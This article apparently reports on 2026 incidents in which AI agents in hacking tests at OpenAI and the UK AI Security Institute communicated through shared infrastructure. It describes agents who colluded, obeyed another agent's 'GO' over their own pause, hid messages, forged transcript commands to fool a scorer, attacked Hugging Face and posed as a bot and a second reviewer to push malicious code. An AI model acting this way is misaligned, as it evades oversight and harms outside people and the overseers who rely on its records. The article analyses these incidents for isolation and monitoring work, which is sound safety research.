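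The group also wasted most of its effort. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The version OpenAI used didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Agents spread the mistaken belief through the board along with the method for calculating flags, and much of the later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get past the nonexistent check.

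### A board where anyone could use any name

The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could post "HOLD" to make others wait, or announce a plan and allow time for a veto. Some agents followed the rules carefully. In one team, only one member was supposed to write to a shared file. When that member fell silent, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. Elsewhere, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

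These rules depended on knowing who had posted what, which the board couldn't check. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign their messages, each with a key it had announced on the board. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

A valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, because the agents had posted their keys on the same open board that they no longer trusted. Car certificates don't have this limitation because an authority issues them. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

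Agents were sometimes too ready to obey each other. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised an attack on Hugging Face's systems as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation to continue. Prompt injection experiments exploit the same trust between agents, though here no outsider had planted the instruction. Deference could also restrain an agent. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

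More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack took part. That figure probably overstates how persuasive the board was because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents refused to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

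### How the board came back

Agents had created a board before the July one. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a file it couldn't access left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. They didn't have to break into anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the store.

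One of OpenAI's teams observed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, and they decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credentials from new work, restricted the requests that agents could make and rebuilt the store. Rebuilding it erased the messages.

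Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and revoked the agents' ability to post them. But according to OpenAI's later account, the board was lost as a side effect of the rebuild, and the leaders handling the outage didn't yet understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI was repairing a security hole and an overloaded service, so the board's return is weak evidence of how agents would respond to a determined effort to keep them apart.

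Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. At first they used the store to request pages with made-up names from a software-hosting site. The store recorded the names, and other agents could read them. The board made of directory names appeared about five hours later, and the agent that started it didn't know about the page names. Agents also hid messages in the descriptions attached to stored files and exchanged files through outside services.

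The research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and erasing the messages had not changed the model. Its agents may therefore have started with a tendency to look for such a channel, though some still took hours to think of using it for messages.

The agents wrote in abbreviated but readable English, which helped the investigators afterwards. In a sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them. But such a record can help prevent harm only if somebody reads it in time. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning in many settings but wasn't doing so in this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, so the monitors it had in July might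 have done worse.

The records were also open to attack. To fool the scorer they imagined, agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found commands or outputs faked in this way in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were obvious small trials, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

### Messages for later test runs

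A second case came to light within weeks, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models through two hacking challenges in July 2026, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

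One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI doesn't say how many agents did so or whether it helped them with the challenge.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they hadn't circumvented any barrier to get it. AISI's sandbox kept them away from the institute's own systems, and none tried to break out. But it didn't isolate them from each other, because they all had access to the same public internet.

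Traces in a public place are also easy to fake. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that describes how an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project. Posing as a bot, the agent left a message that told the next AI agent that read it that the change already had approval. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, which was a small Sybil attack on the project's human maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. An outsider could just as easily have posted a false offer of help for AISI's agents to find.

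The institute cautions that the agents may not have known they were dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed.

### Agents that never found each other

Both of these incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards off, and both included tasks that were or seemed impossible. Agents doing office work under normal controls have less reason to look for help in unusual places. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But that measure doesn't cover communication, and the first notes in May came from agents with ordinary tasks, one of which needed a missing protein database.

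The larger gap is that there is no count of agents that stayed isolated. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and has kept the exact number confidential. If there were at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board made up no more than 6%. The investigators' main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board, so it can't show how many others looked for other agents without finding any, or noticed traces of them and ignored them. Without those numbers, nobody can estimate how likely an isolated agent is to find another. AISI's report similarly gives the number of runs with unsanctioned actions, but not how many later agents came across the messages and left them alone.

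OpenAI also removed some details from the investigators' report, including how it had trained the research model, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. The investigators say that, except where noted, the removals didn't affect anything important to their conclusions. A more serious limitation is that they had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and described the agents' conduct too charitably, but they found no sign that it had lied.

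### What isolation has to cover

OpenAI gave the agents in its hacking test no messaging tool, but they could communicate because each could write a name in the package store and read the names others had written. Lampson's confinement problem covers this kind of route. Isolation therefore depends on the environment that agents share, and an operator can't secure it just by leaving out a messaging feature.

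Blocking directory creation wouldn't have been enough, since the first board of 8 July consisted only of names that agents had asked the store to fetch. To separate the agents, OpenAI would have had to give each its own store, or a fixed collection of packages that requests couldn't change. Separate stores cost more to run, and agents with a fixed collection can't install a package that nobody thought to include.

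OpenAI has since begun building more strongly separated sandboxes, and it now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access for each test. Operators can also check for leaks before a test by having one agent leave a random string wherever it can and another try to find it. A failed search wouldn't prove the environments are separate, because agents with several days and a strong reason to look may find a route the testers missed.
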